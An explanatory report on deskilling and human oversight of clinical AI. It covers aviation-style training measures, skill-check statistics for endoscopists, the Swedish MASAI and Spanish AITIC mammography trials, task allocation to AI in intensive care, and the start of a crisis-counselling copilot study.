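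Billings was not arguing against automation. Crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground fell sharply after airliners began carrying ground-proximity alarms in 1975.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The table sets four of Ong and colleagues' proposals beside the aviation practices they resemble.

| Measure | In aviation | For clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum unaided practice | Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights, for example in good weather | Handle some cases without AI |
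| Scenario-based training | Pilots must train in realistic simulators, in the EU for 48 hours every three years | Practise cases in which the AI fails, and learn when to trust, question or override it |
| Regular engagement | Pilots record altitude, fuel and time to destination, and compare them with the flight plan | Go back over AI-supported decisions in a structured debrief |
| Disengagement | Pilots who lose track of what the automation is doing reduce it step by step or switch it off | Know the tool's operating limits and when to work manually |

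The other main proposal is benchmarking, which means testing clinicians' unaided performance at regular intervals. Ong and colleagues give a medical example, the UK's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly tests the people who grade its images. They point out that hospitals rarely benchmark doctors who have passed their specialty exams, although researchers are keen to benchmark AI systems.

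Some of these measures could easily turn into paperwork. Bainbridge observed that people made to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. A debrief in which a colleague asks why the doctor accepted a particular suggestion is harder to do absent-mindedly than a form.

Such measures have limits. Aviation's reforms were standard practice by the late 1990s, yet in 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle without realising they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed at San Francisco. Hospitals are in a weaker position because patients vary more than aircraft and healthcare has fewer well-funded central bodies to enforce safety rules.

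Health Education England, the body then responsible for training National Health Service (NHS) staff, had published similar ideas earlier. Its guidance, *The risk of deskilling*, suggests that clinicians may need to handle some cases manually, both to preserve their skills and to provide up-to-date human results for checking the AI. The need for these checks would justify some manual work even if nobody's skill declined, because an AI can become less accurate when a hospital's patients or equipment change. The guidance also raises the option of hiding the AI's output until clinicians have made their own assessment, a form of cognitive forcing.

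The European Society for Organ Transplantation has since called for periodic "AI-off" practice (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*). None of the three documents specifies how much practice is enough, and there is hardly any evidence on which to base a figure. The 22 papers in Natali's systematic review of deskilling were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The Polish endoscopists examined almost half their patients without AI, far more than any quota would be likely to require. Their unaided detection rate still fell, although the change in patients may explain much of the drop.

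The quality of the practice probably matters too. If Bainbridge is right that people learn from feedback, an unaided colonoscopy teaches little about missed polyps, because nobody tells the doctor what was missed. A clinic could run the software on the recording afterwards and show the doctor what it marks.

### How many examinations a skill check needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its endoscopists have lost unaided skill since it bought polyp-detection software. It decides to look for a fall as large as the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of unaided examinations it needs in each period is approximately

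n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The two products in the square brackets are 0.203 and 0.174, so n is 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 examinations before and 820 after.

No single doctor can supply that many. A doctor who performs 300 colonoscopies a year, 30 of them without AI, would need 27 years to reach 820. In one year's 30 unaided examinations, the doctor would find adenomas in 8 or 9 patients on average at the old rate and in 6 or 7 at the new one. But a doctor whose skill had not changed could easily find them in as few as 4 or as many as 13. Even comparing 300 unaided examinations in one year with 300 in another would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the fall. A hospital that judged individual doctors on such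 figures would mostly be responding to chance.

Pooling results from several doctors solves part of the problem, because twenty doctors who each perform 41 unaided examinations per period reach the total together. But the formula assumes that every examination is independent, and doctors will not all change by the same amount. A standard correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between doctors. With 41 examinations per doctor and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.8, and the hospital needs 36 doctors instead of 20. The real requirement may be lower, because comparing doctors with their own earlier results removes the lasting differences between them.

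Pooled figures still cannot show which doctors' skills have declined. They can also mislead if the patients change between the two periods, as they did in Poland. Comparison with similar doctors who never used the software would help to distinguish a decline in skill from a change in patients.

A test set of recorded cases can assess one doctor. Suppose a doctor who used to spot the polyp in 80% of video clips containing one declines by about a fifth, as the Polish detection rate did, to 63%. By the same formula, about 110 such clips per test would be enough to detect the decline. The test is more efficient because every one of these clips contains a polyp, whereas many patients have no adenoma. The set would also need clips without polyps, to catch a doctor who scores well by suspecting everything.

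Clips test whether a doctor recognises a polyp, but not whether the doctor exposes the whole bowel wall. A simulator can partly test that skill. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but teaching fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

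People also concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. If AI has made doctors less attentive without reducing their ability, they may do well on a test set and still miss polyps in routine examinations. A hospital therefore has reason to use test sets to assess individuals and pooled results from unaided examinations to assess everyday performance.

Ong and colleagues also suggest "surprise breaks" from AI where its use has become routine. These would come closer to testing everyday habits, but with real patients the doctor must know before starting that the AI is off, because on a colonoscopy screen, software that is off can look the same as software that has found nothing. Deliberate AI errors are safer in a simulator, where they cannot harm a patient. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would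 stop trusting the computer.

### What unaided practice costs patients

Patients examined without AI lose whatever benefit it would have provided. If the software raises the detection rate by 5 percentage points, roughly the increase American veterans' hospitals found, doctors would find adenomas in about 41 fewer patients over 820 unaided examinations. The hospital can avoid this loss for the first 820 by collecting them before it switches the software on, which is also its best chance to get a baseline.

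If the doctor with 300 examinations a year leaves the AI off in 30 of them, adenomas are detected in 1.5 fewer patients. If outages affect another 3 examinations, and regular practice keeps the doctor's unaided detection rate 6 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, the doctor would detect adenomas in about 0.2 more patients during outages, far fewer than the 1.5 missed during practice.

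Practice would break even only if it also raised detection by about half a point in the examinations with the AI on, for instance because the doctor keeps searching more carefully. That is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies did not measure it. Most of the extra adenomas are also tiny, so missing one may do little harm.

How much patients lose from unaided practice depends on the task. They lose little where the AI adds little, as may be true for the experienced German endoscopists. When clinicians can record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, as in reading a scan, the patient loses only a little time. Those first judgements can also test clinicians' skill, if clinicians take them seriously. If a hospital has good evidence that its tool prevents serious harm and cannot show clinicians the output afterwards, it should have them practise unaided on simulators instead of patients.

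### Trainees need different measures

Comparing doctors with their own past performance cannot reveal never-skilling, because a trainee has no earlier level of skill to compare with. A hospital has to compare trainees with a fixed standard, or with people who trained before the tool arrived. Grover gives the example, in a newsletter, of a trainee who performs nearly all their early colonoscopies with the software on. The trainee might have an excellent detection rate, but it would not show what they could find without the software.

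Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence, then monitoring them over the long term. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) makes the milder proposal that trainees draw up the first list of possible diagnoses themselves. It compares always letting the AI go first to learning to drive with the autopilot constantly on. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* recommends different measures at each stage. Medical students should learn how diseases work and typically present before they use AI tools, and their teachers can add plausible but wrong AI-generated answers to practice cases.

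The case for these restrictions rests more on theory than on evidence. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, a summary of a 2026 Nature Medicine paper by Ke and colleagues, Monnerat notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking. Monnerat also distinguishes AI that gives a diagnosis, which may let trainees skip the thinking, from AI that asks questions and gives feedback, which may support their thinking.

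Ong and Sui, in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, draw a similar distinction from two student studies. In one, students actively worked through cases with AI under supervision, as part of a real diagnostic workflow. In the other, more exam-like study, students did not benefit even from AI answers that experts had verified. The studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it counts against a blanket ban, which would also remove tools that make trainees think.

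Trainees can work unaided while their patients still benefit from AI. In colonoscopy, for example, the supervising doctor could watch a second screen on which the software marks suspected polyps, and step in before the trainee moves past one they missed. The trainee would also get immediate feedback.

Any restriction may be harder to enforce than to design. *US Medical Residencies Are Flying Blind on AI Training, National Survey* (2026) reports on a survey of internal medicine programme directors, which found that formal teaching about AI was inconsistent while trainee doctors were already using generative AI informally. A hospital can switch off its own software, but a trainee may still have a chatbot on their phone. *Deskilling dilemma* adds that trainees often know the technology better than their supervisors do.

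Some institutions were responding in 2026. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) has a national framework of AI skills for each stage of training, *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*. Teaching these skills is worthwhile, but it does not show whether people can work without AI.

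### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Doctors have given up skills before without regret. Tanner cites Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, who once worried that young surgeons trained in laparoscopic (keyhole) and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening it.

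Aviation also supports this view. Billings notes that automated navigation replaced the navigator and better radios replaced the radio operator. Airlines let those skills disappear from the cockpit but kept manual flying.

The analogy with keyhole surgery has a weakness. Keyhole surgery replaced one manual skill with another, but the surgeon still decides what to cut and can usually see when something has gone wrong. Diagnostic AI supplies part of the judgement itself, and someone who could not have made the diagnosis may not see its mistakes. During the transition to keyhole surgery, patients also depended on surgeons who might not have had the older skill. Chehade concludes that solutions come if people work towards them.

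Outages are the simplest reason to keep a skill. Yousry (2026), in *Schooled by AI*, describes American trainee doctors on a mission trip in Uganda who lost power while relying on an AI tool. Perez, in *Potential downsides of healthcare's growing dependence on AI*, argues that since every US hospital has backup generators, each should also have a plan for working without AI. How much skill the plan requires depends on how long patients can wait. An emergency department, unlike a colonoscopy clinic, needs someone on every shift who can do tasks such as recognising sepsis or a stroke unaided. A second, independent AI system might cover some outages more cheaply than retraining staff, but it would not help in a power cut.

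Unfamiliar cases are a less certain reason to keep unaided skill. Billings wanted to keep people in charge because they can handle failures that designers did not foresee, such as the catastrophic engine failure on a United Airlines flight at Sioux City in 1989. In 1991, computers could respond to new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains. Language models can now do so in far more domains, so a hospital can no longer assume that a doctor will do better than the AI on an unfamiliar case and has to test both.

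Catching the AI's errors is the best reason to preserve skill, because doctors need to do it every day the tool is running. Physicians' first answers were right in about half the cases that CORA, the dermatology assistant, got wrong. Very experienced mammogram readers corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced readers did. This reason weakens as AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers that a doctor might overrule by mistake.

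Doctors disagree about which skills they should keep. Ong and colleagues want to protect history-taking, physical examination and clinical reasoning. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis but argue that doctors must still weigh each patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the treatment. Speakers at the November 2026 meeting described in AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* likewise urged medical schools to focus on physicians' uniquely human skills.

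*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes another possible path, in which doctors' core skill shifts from memorising facts to checking AI output and fitting it to the patient. Rachael Bedard, a physician who teaches, seems to work this way already. In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), Bedard is confident about what doctors do but less confident about keeping up with a growing body of facts, and finds AI a real help.

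But Bedard learned to practise before these tools existed, and future doctors may not have that foundation. If Bainbridge is right that working knowledge comes only from use, a doctor who has never diagnosed unaided will be poor at checking diagnoses. Medical schools could then drop much memorising but would still have to teach diagnosis, even if doctors later did little of it themselves.

A hospital does not need every clinician to keep every skill. It could let most staff rely on a tool and pay a smaller group to stay proficient without it, provided someone from that group is always on duty for urgent cases. The group would need enough unaided cases to stay in practice, and the hospital would have to keep training successors.

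## Breast screening in Sweden: AI decides how many radiologists read a scan

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, in case one misses a cancer. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in south-west Sweden, an AI system decided which scans got a second reader, and most scans had only one. Radiologists still decided whether each woman needed more tests.

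### Standard double reading

In double reading, each radiologist either clears the scan or recalls the woman for further examination. They can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look again and decide together. The trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), cites a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Screening finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so this is nearly a tenth of the total. But double reading takes twice as much reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

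In Germany, the two radiologists read each scan independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the region where MASAI took place, the second reader sees the first reader's verdict and may be influenced by it. The second reading that the AI removed therefore probably added less than a second reading does in Germany.

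### The AI's two jobs

The software, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. Under the trial's protocol, radiologists were to recall women with these flagged scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists had to read the scan without the marks before turning them on, a form of cognitive forcing. But they could see the score from the start. Lång and colleagues intended this "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely.

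### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening and 172 opted out. The hospital's image archive randomly assigned the other 105,934 to one of two groups after their scans. The women and the staff taking the images did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

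The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and the final paper, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

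| | With AI (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338, or 6.4 per 1,000 (5.7–7.1) | 262, or 5.0 per 1,000 (4.4–5.6) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| False positives (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772, or 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 765, or 1.4% (1.3–1.6) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Interval cancers | 82, or 1.55 per 1,000 (1.23–1.92) | 93, or 1.76 per 1,000 (1.42–2.15) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
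| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | – |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. They are typically more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The confidence interval extends to an 18% increase, so the AI narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the drop from 93 to 82 interval cancers could easily be due to chance.

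The rise in sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, is also hard to interpret. Counting interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, though two random groups of nearly equal size should have had about the same number. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Double reading would probably find some of the extra cancers at the next round. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Both kinds count as successes in the sensitivity figure.

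The types of cancer found offer some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Each group had only three of the lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 with double reading to 100 with AI. Later screening rounds should help show whether the AI found the extra cancers early, in which case the double-reading group would catch up. If a gap remains, some were probably overdiagnosed.

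The 44% saving is in the number of readings, and the time spent on them was not measured. Most of the readings saved were second readings of low-risk scans, which are probably quicker than average, so the saving in time may be smaller. The trial also cannot show whether the triage, the visible scores or the marks led to the detection of extra cancers, because the AI group had all three.

### Who is in command at each level

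| Decision | Who makes it | Can the radiologist reading the scan change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the AI | The screening programme | No |
| Which scores get a second reader | The trial's designers; in routine use, the programme | No |
| Whether this scan gets a second reader | The AI, by its score | Only by sending the case to a consensus meeting |
| Whether to recall this woman | One or two radiologists, or a consensus meeting | Yes |

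Radiologists did overrule the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the women with extra-high-risk scans, although the instructions favoured recall. They also recalled some women whose scans the AI rated low risk. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists recalled 259 of the 30,464 whose scans scored 1 to 7, and six of those recalled had cancer.

Getting a second reader back is harder. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan with a score of 3 can send it to a consensus meeting, but one who has overlooked a cancer has no reason to refer it. Second readers are there to catch that mistake. About 92% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader.

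The threshold for sending a scan to two readers also matters. In the first 80,000 women, 23 of the AI group's 244 detected cancers were in scans that scored 9. Sending these scans to two readers would have added about 3,200 readings, or 7%. If a second reader finds nearly a tenth more cancers, as in the pooled analysis, this would have found about two more, or one for every 1,500 extra readings. The pooled analysis implies one for every 2,300 when every scan gets a second reader. A programme could reasonably decide that the extra readings were worthwhile, but an individual radiologist cannot make that choice.

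The programme's control over the threshold also depends on each score continuing to represent the same level of risk. The supplier had calibrated the software to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but among these women 21% scored 1 and only 7% scored 10. If a software update or a new X-ray machine lowered the scores, only one radiologist would read more of the scans that show cancer, even though nobody had decided on that change. Google had a similar problem when it tried its mammography AI at 12 sites in England's National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that live use revealed a shift in the distribution, so the threshold needed recalibrating.

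Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. Lång told Lund University that it is fairly easy to start, since in principle regions only need to integrate the software into their existing IT systems. Installation may be that simple, but Lång and colleagues also wrote that programmes would need to monitor the algorithm's performance. A region that installs the software without monitoring it has little command over it.

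A programme can switch the AI off only if it has enough staff to manage without it. In the trial, the software failed to score 368 scans, and radiologists double-read them instead. A programme that had cut its staff in line with the 44% saving could not keep up double reading for long.

### The case for role separation

In MASAI, the AI allocated the work, but a radiologist still read every scan. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University and Eric Topol of Scripps Research want AI and radiologists to take separate tasks more often. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their three models:

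1. The AI goes first, for instance by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
2. The radiologist goes first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
3. The AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest.

Rajpurkar and Topol favour the third model, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. They argue that radiologists who share a case with an AI sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes ignore it when it is right. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises an experiment by Rajpurkar's team with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one measure of accuracy, the AI outperformed 78% of them, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Separating the roles would avoid both errors, since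 nobody would have to decide how much to trust the AI on each scan.

In MASAI, radiologists read 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7 to find six cancers, and recalled 253 women who did not have cancer. At 50 scans an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. If the AI had cleared these scans, radiologists would have done about two-thirds fewer readings in the AI group, but six of the 244 cancers detected in that group would have been missed. A programme short of radiologists might save more lives if they used that time to see women with symptoms sooner.

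But MASAI also counts against the claim that sharing cases doesn't work. Its radiologists used the AI's scores and marks and found more cancers than radiologists doing double reading, with almost no increase in false positives. The poor results from sharing chest X-ray cases may not apply to a carefully designed screening programme.

The count of six cancers may also understate what the human readers contribute. Radiologists made 114 of the 440 recalls at scores of 1 to 9 because of a symptom, such as a lump. If no radiologist looked at a case, the programme would need another way to act on symptoms the woman had reported.

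Another objection is that an all-clear from the AI may be unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, warns against using a negative AI result on its own to rule out significant disease. Such results are usually correct, partly because disease is rare. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that cleared everyone would be right 99.4% of the time but would find no cancers. It is therefore more important to measure how many cancers the AI clears, and of what kind. In MASAI, 31 invasive lobular cancers were detected in the AI group and 40 in the double-reading group. The difference could be due to chance, but an AI that tended to miss one type of cancer would repeat the error in every clinic that used it.

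### Scans that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial, AITIC, tested the third model with the same version of Transpara. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast* reports the results, published in March 2026, for 31,301 women in Córdoba. The AI labelled scans with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Two radiologists also read every scan without AI, so no woman depended on the AI's all-clear.

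| | AI clears low-risk scans | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read by radiologists | 11,384 | 31,301 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate met the trial's non-inferiority test. OncoDaily reports that it did not. Recalls rose by 14.8%, so OncoDaily is right if the margin was 5%, as it reports.

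The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and missed 24 that standard reading found. In its post *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares the 54 with only 11 missed cancers. Those 11 were in scans that the AI had cleared. The fair comparison is 54 with 24, because the AI strategy also missed 13 cancers in scans that two radiologists had read with the AI's help.

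All the extra cancers came from the scans that radiologists read with AI support, and clearing the low-risk scans only lost cancers, so a programme could have kept the whole gain and still had someone read the low-risk scans. According to ScreenPoint Medical, 91% of the missed cancers, apparently 10 of the 11, had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers. A single reader would probably have caught about six of the 11, but this would have taken nearly 20,000 readings, or more than 3,000 per cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time. The trial could not assess interval cancers, so its count leaves out any that both strategies missed.

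ScreenPoint Medical says that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use of Transpara. Vara, a Berlin company, announced on 2 September 2026 that it had obtained a European certificate for autonomous use of its own system. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that Vara's system may clear some mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them. The certificate allows screening programmes to use the system this way but does not require them to.

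Britain is testing a more cautious change, in which software replaces the second reader but one person still reads every scan. Yesil (2026) describes the study, which covers 700,000 women at 30 sites, in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. In a pooled analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière found that triage consistently halved radiologists' workload, whereas replacing the second reader might just move work to the meetings that settle disagreements.

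### What happens to the radiologists' skill

MASAI did not measure radiologists' unaided skill. The closest evidence comes from the double-reading group, because the same radiologists read those scans without AI while using it in other sessions. Subtracting the first report's counts from the full results shows that the detection rate in this group fell from 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the earlier women to about 4.6 among the later ones. In the AI group, the rate rose from 6.1 to about 7.2. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the AI and perhaps trusting it more.

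Growing reliance on the AI could produce the same pattern, with better results when it is on and worse results when it is off. But the later part of the double-reading group had only 59 cancers, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The first report may also have left out a few cancers that the registry recorded late, which would distort the subtraction. Even a real fall would not show which radiologists had changed, because two of them read each scan.

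The trial also did more to preserve radiologists' skills than routine use would, because a die roll assigned them to sessions without AI about half the time for 20 months. A region that adopts the AI for every scan has no such sessions. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could lead to over-reliance and more automation bias over time.

Trainees may be affected more. The trial allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone. If nine in ten scans go to a single reader, trainees have far fewer chances to read alongside a colleague, and they see the AI's score before they have learned to judge a scan without it.

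A long follow-up would need a baseline from before the programme introduced AI. As in colonoscopy, it would also need regular test sets, because a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year sees only about 25 detectable cancers in routine screening. The programme could hide the AI score on a random sample of scans until the radiologist had recorded a verdict, then compare those verdicts with ones made when the score was visible.

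It would also need to record interval cancers by AI score, number of readers and software version, and have experts review the earlier scans. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If that share rose among low-scoring scans, the single readers might be looking less carefully, or the AI might be giving low scores to cancers it should have flagged. The hidden-score sample would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

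Finally, the follow-up would need a comparison group screened without the AI. Sweden could compare regions that have adopted it with regions that have not, but only while some regions still rely on double reading.

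## Intensive-care staff and crisis counsellors: choosing which tasks AI should do

In the Swedish trial, researchers started with software and worked out where it could reduce the number of readings. A hospital can also start with its staff's work, listing each task and deciding how much of it, if any, a machine should do.

### Six tasks in intensive care

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, studied which tasks AI should do in intensive-care units (ICUs). Bienefeld observed staff in six units for 30 morning shifts, and the team identified six core tasks from the notes. Nineteen data scientists who work on health AI then took part in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers between rounds. Separately, the team interviewed 25 ICU physicians and 36 nurses.

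The data scientists placed each task on a four-level scale:

1. AI cannot significantly improve on what people do.
2. AI helps people do the task, but always needs them.
3. AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable.
4. AI does the task without human input, and people act only as troubleshooters.

They also said whether AI should be used for the task at all, given any ethical and social concerns.

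| Task | Level chosen | Agreement in the final round | Said AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 73% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90% | 92% |
| Making diagnoses | 2 | 90% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The agreement figures appear to be based on ratings from 11 people rather than 19, because the percentages are fractions of 11 and the paper equates one expert with 9.1%. If so, monitoring passed the 70% threshold for consensus because one person changed their answer in the third round. The clinicians did not take the survey, so their preferred levels are the researchers' interpretation of the interviews.

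Participants disagreed most about diagnosis. Nearly half the data scientists thought AI should not be used for it, some because of bias and opacity, others because they thought it would take away the core of a doctor's work. All the clinicians wanted AI's help with diagnosis, provided they kept the final decision. None worried about their own status, but they did worry about standardised treatment. One nurse pointed out that a blood pressure at which one patient feels fine can make another collapse.

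Clinicians did not bring up biased algorithms, but Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that some algorithms used in patient care had turned out to be racist. A hospital that consulted only its clinicians might have missed this risk, but data scientists consulted alone might have kept a useful tool from doctors who wanted it.

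### Turning the ratings into a method

Bienefeld and colleagues turned their results into a flowchart for hospital managers. If an AI is almost perfectly reliable at a task and raises no ethical or social concerns, they advise full automation. If it is less reliable, they advise level 2 or 3, as long as clinicians can interpret its output or someone else is accountable for it. If clinicians are accountable for a less reliable system they cannot interpret, the researchers advise staying at level 1 or not using it.

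The researchers would consider fully automating a task, rather than keeping a clinician to sign off on it, when an AI performs it at least as well as people but clinicians cannot understand or control the AI. Nurses had a practical reason to agree about monitoring. One said current systems doubled the effort because staff still had to watch the patient's data themselves.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from outside medicine. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Clinicians who check AI-written notes all day might feel the same.

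Full automation leaves staff as troubleshooters, and Bainbridge expected people in that role to lose their skills and their grasp of the current situation.

The list of tasks can also leave out important work. "Monitoring patient data" covers readings from sensors, ventilators and laboratories, but not what a nurse learns by looking at the patient. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, told Scientific American that some patients are visibly unwell but "it doesn't show in the labs, and it doesn't show on the monitor". A follow-up paper, *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2025), counts it as a benefit that automated monitoring would let nurses leave the bedside without missing critical events. Nurses would value that freedom, but they cannot notice a change in a patient's skin while away from the bedside.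 A hospital could avoid the problem by listing "looking at the patient" as a separate task and setting aside time for it.

Ratings of what AI can do also go out of date, so Bienefeld and colleagues recommend frequent re-evaluation. One data scientist considered AI solutions "far too narrow" for diagnosis, but language models have since outscored doctors on written cases. Opinions about what AI *should* do may last longer. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, a scenario-based study from October 2026, ICU nurses again accepted help with documentation and monitoring but opposed handing over clinical judgement. Like many of the people interviewed in 2024, they were mostly describing expectations rather than experience.

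### What researchers have built and tested since

The follow-up paper predicts that, at the chosen levels, ICU physicians would keep their autonomy in diagnosis and prescribing but might lose some in analysing data. Nurses, who currently need a physician's sign-off before giving medication, could gain autonomy because AI support might let them take on more themselves. That would require changes to their education and legal responsibilities. These projections come from units working without AI, so they do not show that choosing tasks this way improves care.

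*Construction and prototype effect evaluation of a multi-agent collaborative system* describes an operating-room prototype. Its developers matched five nursing roles, including scheduling and counting instruments, with software agents, and left final judgement and execution to the nurses. They started from the nurses' work, but they gave every role an agent, which is different from asking which tasks should have one.

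Tests of AI in real nursing work are rare. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports. In 13, the AI met the review's definition of agentic, meaning that it pursued a goal through several steps, adapted to what it found, and used outside tools or passed work on. Only two of those 13 evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. None of the 28 studied who was accountable after an AI error, and the evidence did not establish that AI reduced nurses' total workload.

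Starting from the job can also show that staff would prefer an improvement other than AI, which designers can't learn by asking only how much AI each task should have. *Preferences of ICU Nurses for Improving Their Work System* describes a study in which experienced ICU nurses compared 17 possible improvements. Workload and staffing came first, and better equipment and technology came fourth.

### A copilot for crisis counsellors

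The ICU panel unanimously opposed using AI to interact with patients. A crisis hotline in India has used it for a similar purpose. The hotline offers free counselling around the clock on WhatsApp, and its counsellors often handle several distressed people at once. In March 2025, it added a "copilot", a language model that drafts a reply when the counsellor asks for one. Counsellors can send, edit or discard the draft, and they don't have to use the copilot.

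Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, surveyed 56 of the 69 counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month. They also interviewed 20 counsellors, observed eight sessions and analysed messages from the first seven months.

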